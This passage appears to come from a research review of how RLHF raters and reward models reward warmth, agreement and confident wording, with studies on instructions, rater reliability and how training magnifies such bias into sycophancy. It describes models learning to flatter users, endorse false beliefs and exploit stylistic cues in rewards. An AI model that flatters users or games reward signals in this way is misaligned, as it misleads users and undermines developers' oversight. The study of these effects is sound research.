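Yet people don't always prefer the answer that sounds least human. When Cheng and colleagues merely instructed the model to sound less human, its answers often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic", and people disliked them. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that some warmth helps a chatbot but more adds little. Raters may want an answer to be readable and courteous but find any further friendliness wordy.

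Automatic tests of the retrained models show how tone can be mistaken for quality. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher, the less human-like copy improved from 0.65 to 0.70 overall but got worse at judging ordinary conversation. Cheng and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from style. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong solutions and almost none of the right ones, so a model could do well by preferring solutions without "I" instead of checking the mathematics.

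They also looked at conversations in which a model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The more convincing answers were less warm than the less convincing ones and no more human-like in tone. Again there is no sign that sounding like a person helped, this time in changing what people believe rather than what they like.

### Claims about the model and kindness to the user

"Human-like" behaviours include both friendly greetings and claims to have feelings, which a single score cannot separate. Kim, Bowler and Gatys treated such behaviours separately in *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*. In March and April 2026 they generated 21,000 conversations between simulated users and four widely used models. People then judged 1,077 of the models' replies, with three raters for each.

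The raters first marked which of fourteen behaviours a reply contained. In some, the model made claims about itself, such as having emotions, a personal history or a body. Others concerned the relationship with the user, such as empathy, agreement and talk of friendship or romance. A third group kept some distance from the user, such as refusing a request or acknowledging the limits of an AI. For each behaviour they found, raters judged how appropriate it was from a language model, and then how appropriate the same reply would have been from a human. They also rated how helpful the reply was and how it might affect the user.

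Raters judged all three self-referential behaviours, and any suggestion of being the user's friend or partner, less appropriate from a model than from a human. They also rated replies with these features lower for helpfulness and for likely effect on the user. They rated replies with empathy or agreement higher on both measures. When raters noticed empathy, they gave it the top mark for appropriateness 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for agreement.

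Raters thus distinguished between kinds of warmth that the tone score combines. One objected to "I'm here for you!" and suggested "I'm here to help" instead. Both phrases are friendly and begin with "I", but the first implies a relationship rather than a service. A rater with this preference would reward some anthropomorphic cues and penalize others, and the effects could largely cancel out in an average.

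There are several reasons to be cautious about the helpfulness results. Self-referential behaviour was most common in role-play and romantic conversations, and the analysis did not adjust for the type of conversation. Raters may have found flirtatious replies unhelpful regardless of any claims they contained about the model. All the raters worked for one American technology company and rated the replies as part of their jobs, which probably made them stricter than ordinary users about romance. They had also just listed each reply's human-like behaviours and judged whether a machine should behave that way, which likely made them rate replies containing claims of emotion less favourably. An RLHF rater, who is asked only which answer is better, might overlook such claims.

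The same procedure should have made raters more suspicious of empathy and agreement, yet both were still associated with higher ratings. Some raters' comments suggest that people can recognise flattery without always marking it down. One said that a reply felt "a bit like a sycophant" but still marked its agreement as appropriate. Another complained about a model that fully endorsed a plan to gamble away an inheritance in Las Vegas.

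### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others were equal. Using these features, they correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices held out from the fitting, nearly as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

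Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether an answer won, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Raters gave some credit for both, so an answer that matched the user's views could make up for being a little less truthful.

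These figures don't show whether the agreement was a fault. If a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the better answer will agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then compared how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points for three datasets. The third, Community Alignment, comes from raters in five countries and was designed to study differences in values.

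| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally agreeable in most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and this was also the most common result in HH-RLHF. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. By comparison, the less human-like Llama won about 53 per cent of its decided contests. Raters seem to care more about agreement than about a human-like tone, though the two figures come from quite different tests.

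Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say raters generally like being agreed with and so teach models to flatter, since much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is right. This is a fair reading of HH-RLHF, where the preference was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It fits Chatbot Arena poorly, because the largest margin in the table is for moral or personal claims that the answers ought to have challenged. That figure may be imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category of about that size would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, voters would have favoured answers that took the user's side when the user was wrong.

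Differences in who was judging may explain some of the contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so a reply that endorses a mistaken view often endorses the voter's. In HH-RLHF, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, paid raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Raters for Community Alignment were thinking about values in general. Judges seem to have favored flattery on invalid moral claims more the closer they were to being the person flattered, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure of the cause.

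A separate test by Sharma and colleagues shows that people can choose a false answer even when it flatters somebody else. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two kinds of reply to a user who stated one. Some replies corrected the user and explained why, and others agreed as persuasively as possible. Other people, who could not look anything up, then chose between the replies. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because these raters had not stated the misconception themselves, they had less pride at stake than the user, though some may have believed it too. They could also be misled by a well-argued falsehood, much as readers of assertive answers overlooked errors.

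The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 versions of each false reply and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters would rarely see such convincing flattery in their ordinary work, at least from the models of 2023. When the researchers gave the same choices to the reward model used for Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, it preferred the false reply to a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the false reply to a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time on the full set. Evidently, a true answer needs some explanation to compete with a persuasive false one.

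Cheng and others later extended the idea to social sycophancy, which includes flattering a user's behaviour and self-image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng's team found significantly more of it in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets, although the differences were again small. Studies led by Cheng have therefore found that people slightly prefer flattery, even though they also slightly dislike a human-like tone.

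### What wins votes in the Arena

Chatbot Arena has been particularly influential because developers advertise their places in its rankings. Movva and colleagues found effects in its votes that look rather different from a preference for charm. Using headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points with length held constant, and refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. If charm wins anywhere, it should win on the Arena, because users are free to vote for whatever they enjoy.

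Headings and bullet points make an answer look like a well-organised report, and few people talk that way. Users' liking for this formatting may be a preference for presentation over substance, but it has little to do with seeing a person behind the text. Their dislike of refusals probably reflects what they came to the site for. Both effects are larger than any the preference data show for human-like tone. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with users' choices but may not cause them. They also removed questions with a definite right answer, such as mathematics, because their method cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

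The Arena's operators have tried to correct for presentation with a method called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of A beating B become

r(A) − r(B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

where style covers an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, with a separate β for each. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates how much each element of style helps an answer to win, and the adjusted scores r then rank the models as if their answers had looked alike. In its original form the method did not adjust for friendliness, humour or flattery, so a model could still gain votes through any of these.

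Developers can gain a higher rank by tuning a model for such votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it described as optimised for conversation, and this version reached second place in the Arena. Its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version Meta had released to the public was plainer and later ranked far lower. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model.

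The episode is certainly a reason to doubt that voters punish a chatty personality, but it doesn't prove that they reward one, although people often cite it as proof. Meta changed many things at once, including the length of the answers, and no one can tell from the ranking which changes earned the votes. An enthusiastic answer may also win because it praises the user's question, in which case the episode would be evidence about flattery.

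### Disliking the persona and rewarding the praise

These findings don't conflict if friendliness includes separate qualities that people can judge differently. Someone could dislike a model's claims about itself, such as "I remember feeling that way at your age," but reward statements about the user, such as "You were right to be angry with him." The raters in Kim and colleagues' study did much the same.

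The two kinds of sentence also differ in how easily a rater can tell that they are false. Anyone who knows that a model wrote the answer knows that it was never young, and can reject the claim without research. Whether the user was right to be angry is much harder to judge, because the rater has heard only the user's account, which will usually make the anger look justified. An answer that agrees will then seem perceptive as well as kind. The bias is stronger still when users judge answers to their own questions, because people naturally count an answer that confirms their beliefs as accurate.

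Raters can respond this way without seeing a mind in the model, just as readers can enjoy a horoscope that calls them sensitive and misunderstood without picturing its author. Seeing a mind could still make the praise more welcome, since approval means more from someone able to judge. If so, believing that the model is intelligent would matter more than believing that it has feelings, in line with Colombatto and colleagues' results on advice. But nobody measured mind attribution in any of these datasets, so they cannot show whether raters who credited the model with more understanding were also more susceptible to its agreement.

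Checking answers for human-like tone can miss flattery. "The plan is excellent and the criticism of it is unfair" contains no "I", no feelings and no greeting, so it would probably get a low score for human-like tone, but it would still delight a user with a bad plan. If raters mark down claims to be a person and reward agreement, training on their choices could make a model sound more impersonal while it flatters users more.

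## Studies of rater instructions and rater reliability

Instructions change which answers raters choose, at least in simple tasks. But no study has yet shown that telling raters to ignore charm or confidence stops a personable or confident answer from seeming more accurate than it is. Raters are also poor at identifying what influenced them.

### What developers have told raters

In 2022 Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set an order of priority for truthfulness and helpfulness, which gave raters some guidance when the two conflicted. DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow included bans on claiming a body, feelings or a human identity. These bans address anthropomorphism directly, but they apply to the model's claims about itself, which the raters in Kim, Bowler and Gatys's study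 already disliked. They do not cover undeserved praise for the user or confident mistakes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that when "helpful" is left undefined, one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If the second rater chooses a consoling answer over an informative one, she is doing the task as she understands it. Whether her choice is a distortion depends on what the developers wanted, which they have not told her.

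Nvidia, by contrast, gave its raters detailed instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for these raters, whom the company Scale AI supplied. Raters scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then chose the better one. When choosing, they had to give priority to following the user's instructions, then to correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and prefer an answer that corrected a false assumption in the question. If two answers were equal in every other respect, they had to choose the shorter one.

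The guidelines tell raters to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. This rule directly discourages unearned confidence, but raters can apply it only if they realise that the question has no definite answer. One of the guidelines' examples asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses say 8 pm and 10 pm, without hedging. The rater should reject both, because the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. A rater who didn't check might pick whichever response sounded more confident.

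The published rules do not mention friendliness, empathy or claims to have feelings. Raters could still penalize a chatty opening under the rule against unnecessary words, but they probably would not penalize a short "I'm so sorry."

Guidelines from 2025 and 2026 vary just as much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes studies of length, jargon, structure and sycophancy. The researchers asked people to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which drew their attention to one of the features under test. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters compared answers to programming requests on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and anthropomorphism, and the researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion.

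A preference for the friendlier of two answers could therefore count as an error under Nvidia's rules but as a legitimate result in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Anyone who pools preference data from several projects is combining ratings made by different criteria.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), 37 professional raters marked whether particular human-like behaviours appeared in 924 dialogue turns. The researchers told them that they were reading "a conversation between two people", although a model had written one side. This may have kept the raters' opinions about AI from affecting their marking, but it also meant that they thought they were judging a person. A rater who believes a human is speaking may not think "I grew up near the sea" is worth marking.

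### What raters say about their reasons

Nvidia's raters also had to explain their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check what the raters discussed. They found helpfulness in 77.5 per cent of the explanations and correctness in 61.4 per cent, but stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness in only 5.9 per cent. Sycophantic factors appeared in 1.4 per cent, and most of those were about matching the prompt's writing style. Raters mentioned agreement with views the user had stated in only 0.3 per cent.

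Wang and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But they had no comparison group, so raters might have mentioned style just as rarely without the guidance. The guidelines also listed which reasons counted, so a paid rater who preferred an answer because it was friendly would have had a strong incentive to give a different reason.

They also contrast their figures with earlier work, including that of Sharma and colleagues, in which such factors substantially influenced judgements. The two kinds of evidence are not comparable, because Sharma and colleagues inferred the influence of agreement from raters' choices and did not rely on raters to mention it. Agreement could have influenced Nvidia's raters just as much without appearing in their explanations.

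A rater's explanation can be honest and still hide the influence of tone. Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers. A rater misled in this way would sincerely write that the assertive answer was more accurate, and researchers analysing the reasons would count this under correctness. Some of the 61.4 per cent counted under correctness may therefore reflect the influence of tone, even though the low figure for style seems to rule it out.

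Psychologists have known for decades that people overlook influences on their own choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason. Position may also have influenced Nvidia's raters, though less strongly. They preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that better models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured whatever they had read last. If raters did favour the last response, they presumably would not have given that as a reason.

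Eye movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on what raters say. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes recording raters' eye movements as they read the answers they compare. In one example, the rater lingered on an odd remark in the chosen answer about using mayonnaise as a weapon. Such data could show whether raters dwell on "I'm so sorry" or skip past it, but not whether the phrase made them like the answer more, because people also stare at things that annoy them.

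### Explaining a choice one did not make

A more direct test of raters' explanations is to switch the answer they are explaining. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online and had each choose the better answer in 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After some choices, a new page showed only the answer they had selected and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

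Participants pointed out the switch on only 9 per cent of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by describing the link with the planet Venus. When the page then displayed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications written after an undetected switch were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write.

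This is strong evidence that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, but weaker evidence that their original choices were arbitrary. Participants could no longer see the other answer, so they had to remember which of two short and often mediocre texts they had picked a moment earlier. Some may have noticed the switch and kept quiet, perhaps taking it for a technical fault. Forty per cent showed some awareness of it, and nine people described it afterwards despite never having objected during the task. Some justifications also matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it.

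Wu argues that such failures threaten the data used for RLHF. In ordinary rating work, though, the software records a choice when the rater makes it, and nobody switches the answers afterwards. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices. Many developers ask raters to justify their choices, hoping to make them more careful. This may work, but a justification cannot confirm that the rater followed the instructions.

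### Randomised tests of training and wording

The best way to test whether instructions work is to vary them at random and look at what people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with routes on a grid rather than with text. Participants compared two short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. They had already learned that the vehicle loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

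People can sensibly judge a route by the points collected so far or by how good the decisions were. A vehicle that detours for coins may have more points than one heading straight for the destination, even though heading straight there was the better decision. The researchers tried to steer people towards one standard or the other and measured how many choices agreed with it.

In one experiment, they displayed the relevant number beside each route to groups of about 40 people. In another, they taught people the standard, gave them a worked example and let them practise with feedback. In a variant, they taught the standard in the delivery task and tested people in a different game about a spaceship. In the last experiment, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects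 better decision-making?" These later experiments had nine or ten people in each group.

| What changed | Standard encouraged | Choices that fitted it: control group | Choices that fitted it: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Good decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Good decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
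| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Good decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Good decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training had substantial effects, while wording had a moderate effect on one standard and none on the other. People already tended to judge routes by their decisions, which left less room to increase that tendency. The exact figures are unreliable because the groups were small. Each group of nine or ten people made several hundred choices, and the significance tests treated those choices as if they were independent.

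The new game produced the most useful result for anyone writing rater guidelines. People who had learned to judge decisions agreed with their standard more than people who had learned to count points agreed with theirs (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it no better than the control group. They also found it harder to concentrate and thought they were worse at applying their standard. Raters may agree with an instruction and still fail to follow it because it takes too much effort.

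The wording of a question can also have an unintended effect. For a version of the task with chance events, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a question to encourage people to judge a route by its expected outcome, but it shifted their choices significantly towards judging decisions instead. The researchers had chosen their questions by voting among themselves, which is probably more care than most rating instructions receive.

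These results are hard to apply to an instruction such as "ignore the tone." Participants in the grid tasks knew exactly how the points worked and could see everything they needed. To discount confident wording, a rater has to estimate how accurate the answer would have seemed without it, and nothing on the screen shows that. Raters could more easily follow a question such as "Which answer is more accurate?", and asking it in place of "Which do you prefer?" might well reduce the weight they put on warmth. It would do less to reduce the effect of confidence, since Hosking and colleagues asked raters specifically about factual errors and confident wording still misled them.

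Telling raters what their ratings are for may also influence those ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people judged differently when they believed their judgements would train a system. Sometimes they overrode their own view to teach the system a norm they wanted it to have. A rater who thinks chatbots should be kinder might therefore choose the kinder answer without finding it better.

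### Raters who disagree with themselves

Instructions can only guide raters whose judgements are reasonably stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF verdicts only 56.1 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

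Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this instability in two public datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. They had selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so this proportion does not measure how common such ratings are overall.

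A greeting gives raters almost nothing to judge except its manner. If they have no settled view of how a model should say hello, their ratings of friendliness will be noisy. This noise mostly averages out. But raters without a settled view may also be easier to sway, so a small cue could affect their ratings of a greeting more than their ratings of an answer about tax law.

Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They found that for 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency shifts verdicts in one direction rather than only adding random error.

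Some of this may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. They called a rater inconsistent for giving similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can hardly give scores that far apart, so severe raters would look consistent whether or not they had thought carefully. Removing any large group of raters would also reverse some close votes. The finding concerns harm ratings of single prompts, so we cannot infer from the 18.6 per cent figure how many comparisons between answers would change. It is also unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

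Filtering has a more basic weakness as a remedy for distortion, because a rater who always picks the warmer answer is consistent and will pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about raters who consistently read "helpful" in an unintended way.

Checks on agreement between raters have the same limitation. Agreement among Nvidia's raters was moderate at first, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each task and dropped tasks where raters still differed widely or had no clear preference. This procedure removes careless verdicts, but if confident wording misleads most raters, it will also remove the verdicts of the few who noticed the error.

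Dropping close comparisons might reduce a bias towards warmth, since a friendly opening is most likely to sway a rater when two answers are otherwise about equal. It would not reliably help with confident mistakes. Nvidia's guidelines asked raters for the strongest verdict when one answer was right and the other wrong, so a rater who believed a confident error would have recorded a strong preference for it.

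### The rater-strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026) that raters who work under prolonged strain come to prefer comforting answers, a bias whose cause no wording of the instructions could remove. Many people who do this work face high quotas and insecure contracts, and some also label violent or abusive material. After weeks of it, they may favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice.

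The two researchers have collected no data, but they make five predictions:

1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. In trained models, this style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
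4. When users are in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical suggestions and referrals.
5. On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support and less likely to give a standard refusal.

Their arithmetic shows why a large workforce would not solve the problem. If strain affects a fifth of all judgements and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases, its overall chance of winning rises by three points. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent, for example, is a lead of about 0.12 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Hiring more people under the same conditions leaves this lead unchanged. It may also add little information. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group are even slightly correlated (0.1), a thousand raters provide only as much information as 48 independent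 ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that these figures are invented. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how many people who compare answers have had similar experiences. Only the first prediction directly concerns raters' choices, and outsiders cannot test it because companies keep the necessary records private. The second is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since any competent model would be more comforting about a death than about a train timetable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare it with a rival account in which training makes a model equally warm on every subject, which few people would expect.

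Their planned pilot study would not test the hypothesis either, because it would use the open model Tulu 3, and GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train that model. The pilot would measure comforting language in three versions of Tulu 3 to check whether the measurements are reliable.

The idea is still worth testing. Strained raters might put more weight on warmth because they need comfort themselves, which could produce emotionally fluent models even if raters don't attribute minds to them. If so, shorter shifts and better support would help more than any guideline. A company could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning the same comparisons to raters at the start and end of a shift.

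### Remedies at the rating stage

Coyne recommends asking raters separate questions about accuracy and tone. This makes a bias easier to find, but it doesn't stop tone from affecting the accuracy rating, and putting the questions side by side may strengthen that effect. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared an AI answer with one by a real user of a discussion platform. On the same page, they said which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. The researchers told them to treat these as separate judgements, but nothing ensured that they did. Giving the two questions to different people would be safer.

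Detailed training looks promising for emotional answers in particular. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) describes a manual for rating advice in which sympathy may displace the user's goal. Two raters without special expertise received descriptions of the scores, worked examples and a comprehension check, then scored 191 items on three scales. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.79 to 0.89, and their average scores agreed about as closely with the researchers' scores. People can evidently learn to apply a standard that weighs comfort against usefulness. But the study had only two raters and no untrained group for comparison, and raters who agree closely with the researchers would also share any biases the researchers had.

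Telling raters to check facts is not enough, since Hosking and colleagues' raters already had that instruction. Requiring a link or quotation for each disputed fact would at least show when a rater had not checked. Feedback may help more, as it did for the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and tell raters afterwards which confident errors they had missed. However, the students were talking to a model, and it is uncertain whether raters would learn the same lesson from finished texts.

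Experts are more likely to recognise a wrong dose without looking it up. The best evidence for using them is that Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their raters did, but the researchers also had a hypothesis to test, so expertise may not explain the difference. The case for experts is weaker on questions of tone, since a pharmacist has no special authority on how much sympathy a frightened parent wants.

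Another option is to rewrite both answers in the same neutral style before raters see them, so that raters don't have to notice or resist the influence of style. The developers could then apply each verdict to the original answers, and an answer could no longer win because of a friendly opening. The main danger is that rewriting changes the content, as the cautious instruction did to the sloe gin recipe. The rewritten answers might also sound mechanical, but this matters less if both do. Someone would still have to decide separately how warm the model should be. None of the studies tested this method, although it follows most directly from their findings.

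Model judges would not tire as people do, but other people's opinions would still sway them. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was visible. But when Wu told models that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91 per cent of the time. In an ordinary comparison no user applies such pressure, though a prompt that contains the user's opinion might have a similar effect.

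The remaining remedy is to remind raters that the model has no feelings, or that it only predicts words. The closest test of this is the machine video, which seemed to make people warier of self-contradictory answers. None of the studies of instructions or rater reliability measured how much mind raters attributed to the model. *Too Good to Be Real?* came closest with its question about which answer looked more human, but that question measures guesses about who wrote the answer. It is therefore unknown whether any instructions change what raters believe about a model's mind, or whether changing that belief would alter their choices.

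## What reward models and trained models learn from biased ratings

Training can turn a slight bias in raters' choices into a strong habit in the model. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a language model answers a question in one of two ways, equally often. One answer is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but charming. Raters give 1.0 point for correctness and 0.4 for charm. A rater who spots the error scores the correct answer 0.6 points higher and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, chooses it 64.6 per cent of the time. A rater who misses the error thinks both answers are correct, scores the charming one 0.4 points higher, and chooses the correct one 40.1 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of raters spot the error, raters choose the correct answer in 47.5 per cent of comparisons.

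The vote is nearly even, and a reward model fitted to it gives the wrong answer a lead of only 0.10 points. The last stage of training magnifies this lead. When developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result follows a known formula, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). With a fairly light penalty, it might be

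new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / 0.1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and 0.1 is the weight of the penalty. A lead of 0.10 points then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.8, and the trained model gives that answer about 73 per cent of the time. With half the penalty, it would do so 88 per cent of the time. The outcome depends heavily on how many raters spot the error:

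| Raters who spot the error | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.1% | 98% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 52.3% | 28% |
| 70% | 57.2% | 5% |
| 100% | 64.6% | 0.2% |

Raters like charm equally in every row, but it does almost no harm when they all spot the mistake. Missed errors alone also do limited harm. If raters did not favour charm, those who missed the error would choose at random, and the 30 per cent who spotted it would be enough to bring wrong answers down to about 6 per cent. Tone therefore matters most where accuracy is hard to check. The example may understate the problem for confident wording, because Hosking and colleagues' raters reported fewer errors in assertive answers. Such wording would make the answer more attractive and also lower the share of raters who spot the error.

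Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light training, a model will agree with users' false beliefs more often if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Under heavier training, the average reward can fail to predict the change because answers with the highest rewards get exponentially more weight. A few answers that agree with the user and earn exceptional rewards can outweigh many corrections that earn good ones.

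The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model in the example had initially given the wrong answer only 1 per cent of the time, training would have raised this to just under 3 per cent. A model that already answers correctly, regardless of what the user believes, is therefore fairly safe from a small bias in its reward. But Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their computational experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

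The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' verdict on this pair of answers. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, using only the text. The text shows an answer's tone but often not whether its claims are true, so a reward model could easily rely on tone more than the raters did.

### Confidence in the reward

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a stated level of confidence changes an answer's score. They took pairs of good and bad answers from the RewardBench test of reward models and added a line to each answer giving a random confidence rating out of 10. In some comparisons, the two answers were identical except for this rating. The reward models they tested consistently scored the copy with a rating of 7 to 10 higher than the copy with a rating of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad.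 When the bad answer had the high rating and the good answer had the low one, the models chose the bad answer much more often than they did without ratings.

Raters cannot have directly taught reward models to prefer high confidence scores, because the training data generally contain no such scores, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have generalised from confident wording, which raters tend to reward. They may also have treated "Confidence: 9" as a sign that someone had given the answer, in which case the result would be weak evidence about raters.

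*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models with ordinary hedges, which are closer to what raters see. The models scored answers to questions of fact, mathematics and reasoning, some beginning "The answer is" and others "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a correct answer higher without a hedge and a wrong answer higher with one, because the hedge warns the reader. All five models instead scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one, by 22.6 per cent on average.

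These were mostly recent models, and one led a public ranking of reward models at the time, so the bias is not limited to early systems. However, the hedge used the first person and the direct statement did not. Cheng and colleagues found that people slightly prefer answers that sound less human, so a reward model could have learned to mark down "I" as well as doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues used an impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but", in their search-engine experiment, and adding one like it here would separate the two effects.

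### Where reward models depart from people

Some of the distortion comes from the reward models themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared human preferences with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, while trying to keep the rest the same. For example, the flattering version of an answer about exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people compared each rewritten answer with a plainer version, and the models contradicted the majority in 39.4 per cent of tests.

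The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. In their training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer only 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can evidently turn a slight tendency in the data into a rule it applies everywhere, even though the tendency may exist only because good answers happened to be technical. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

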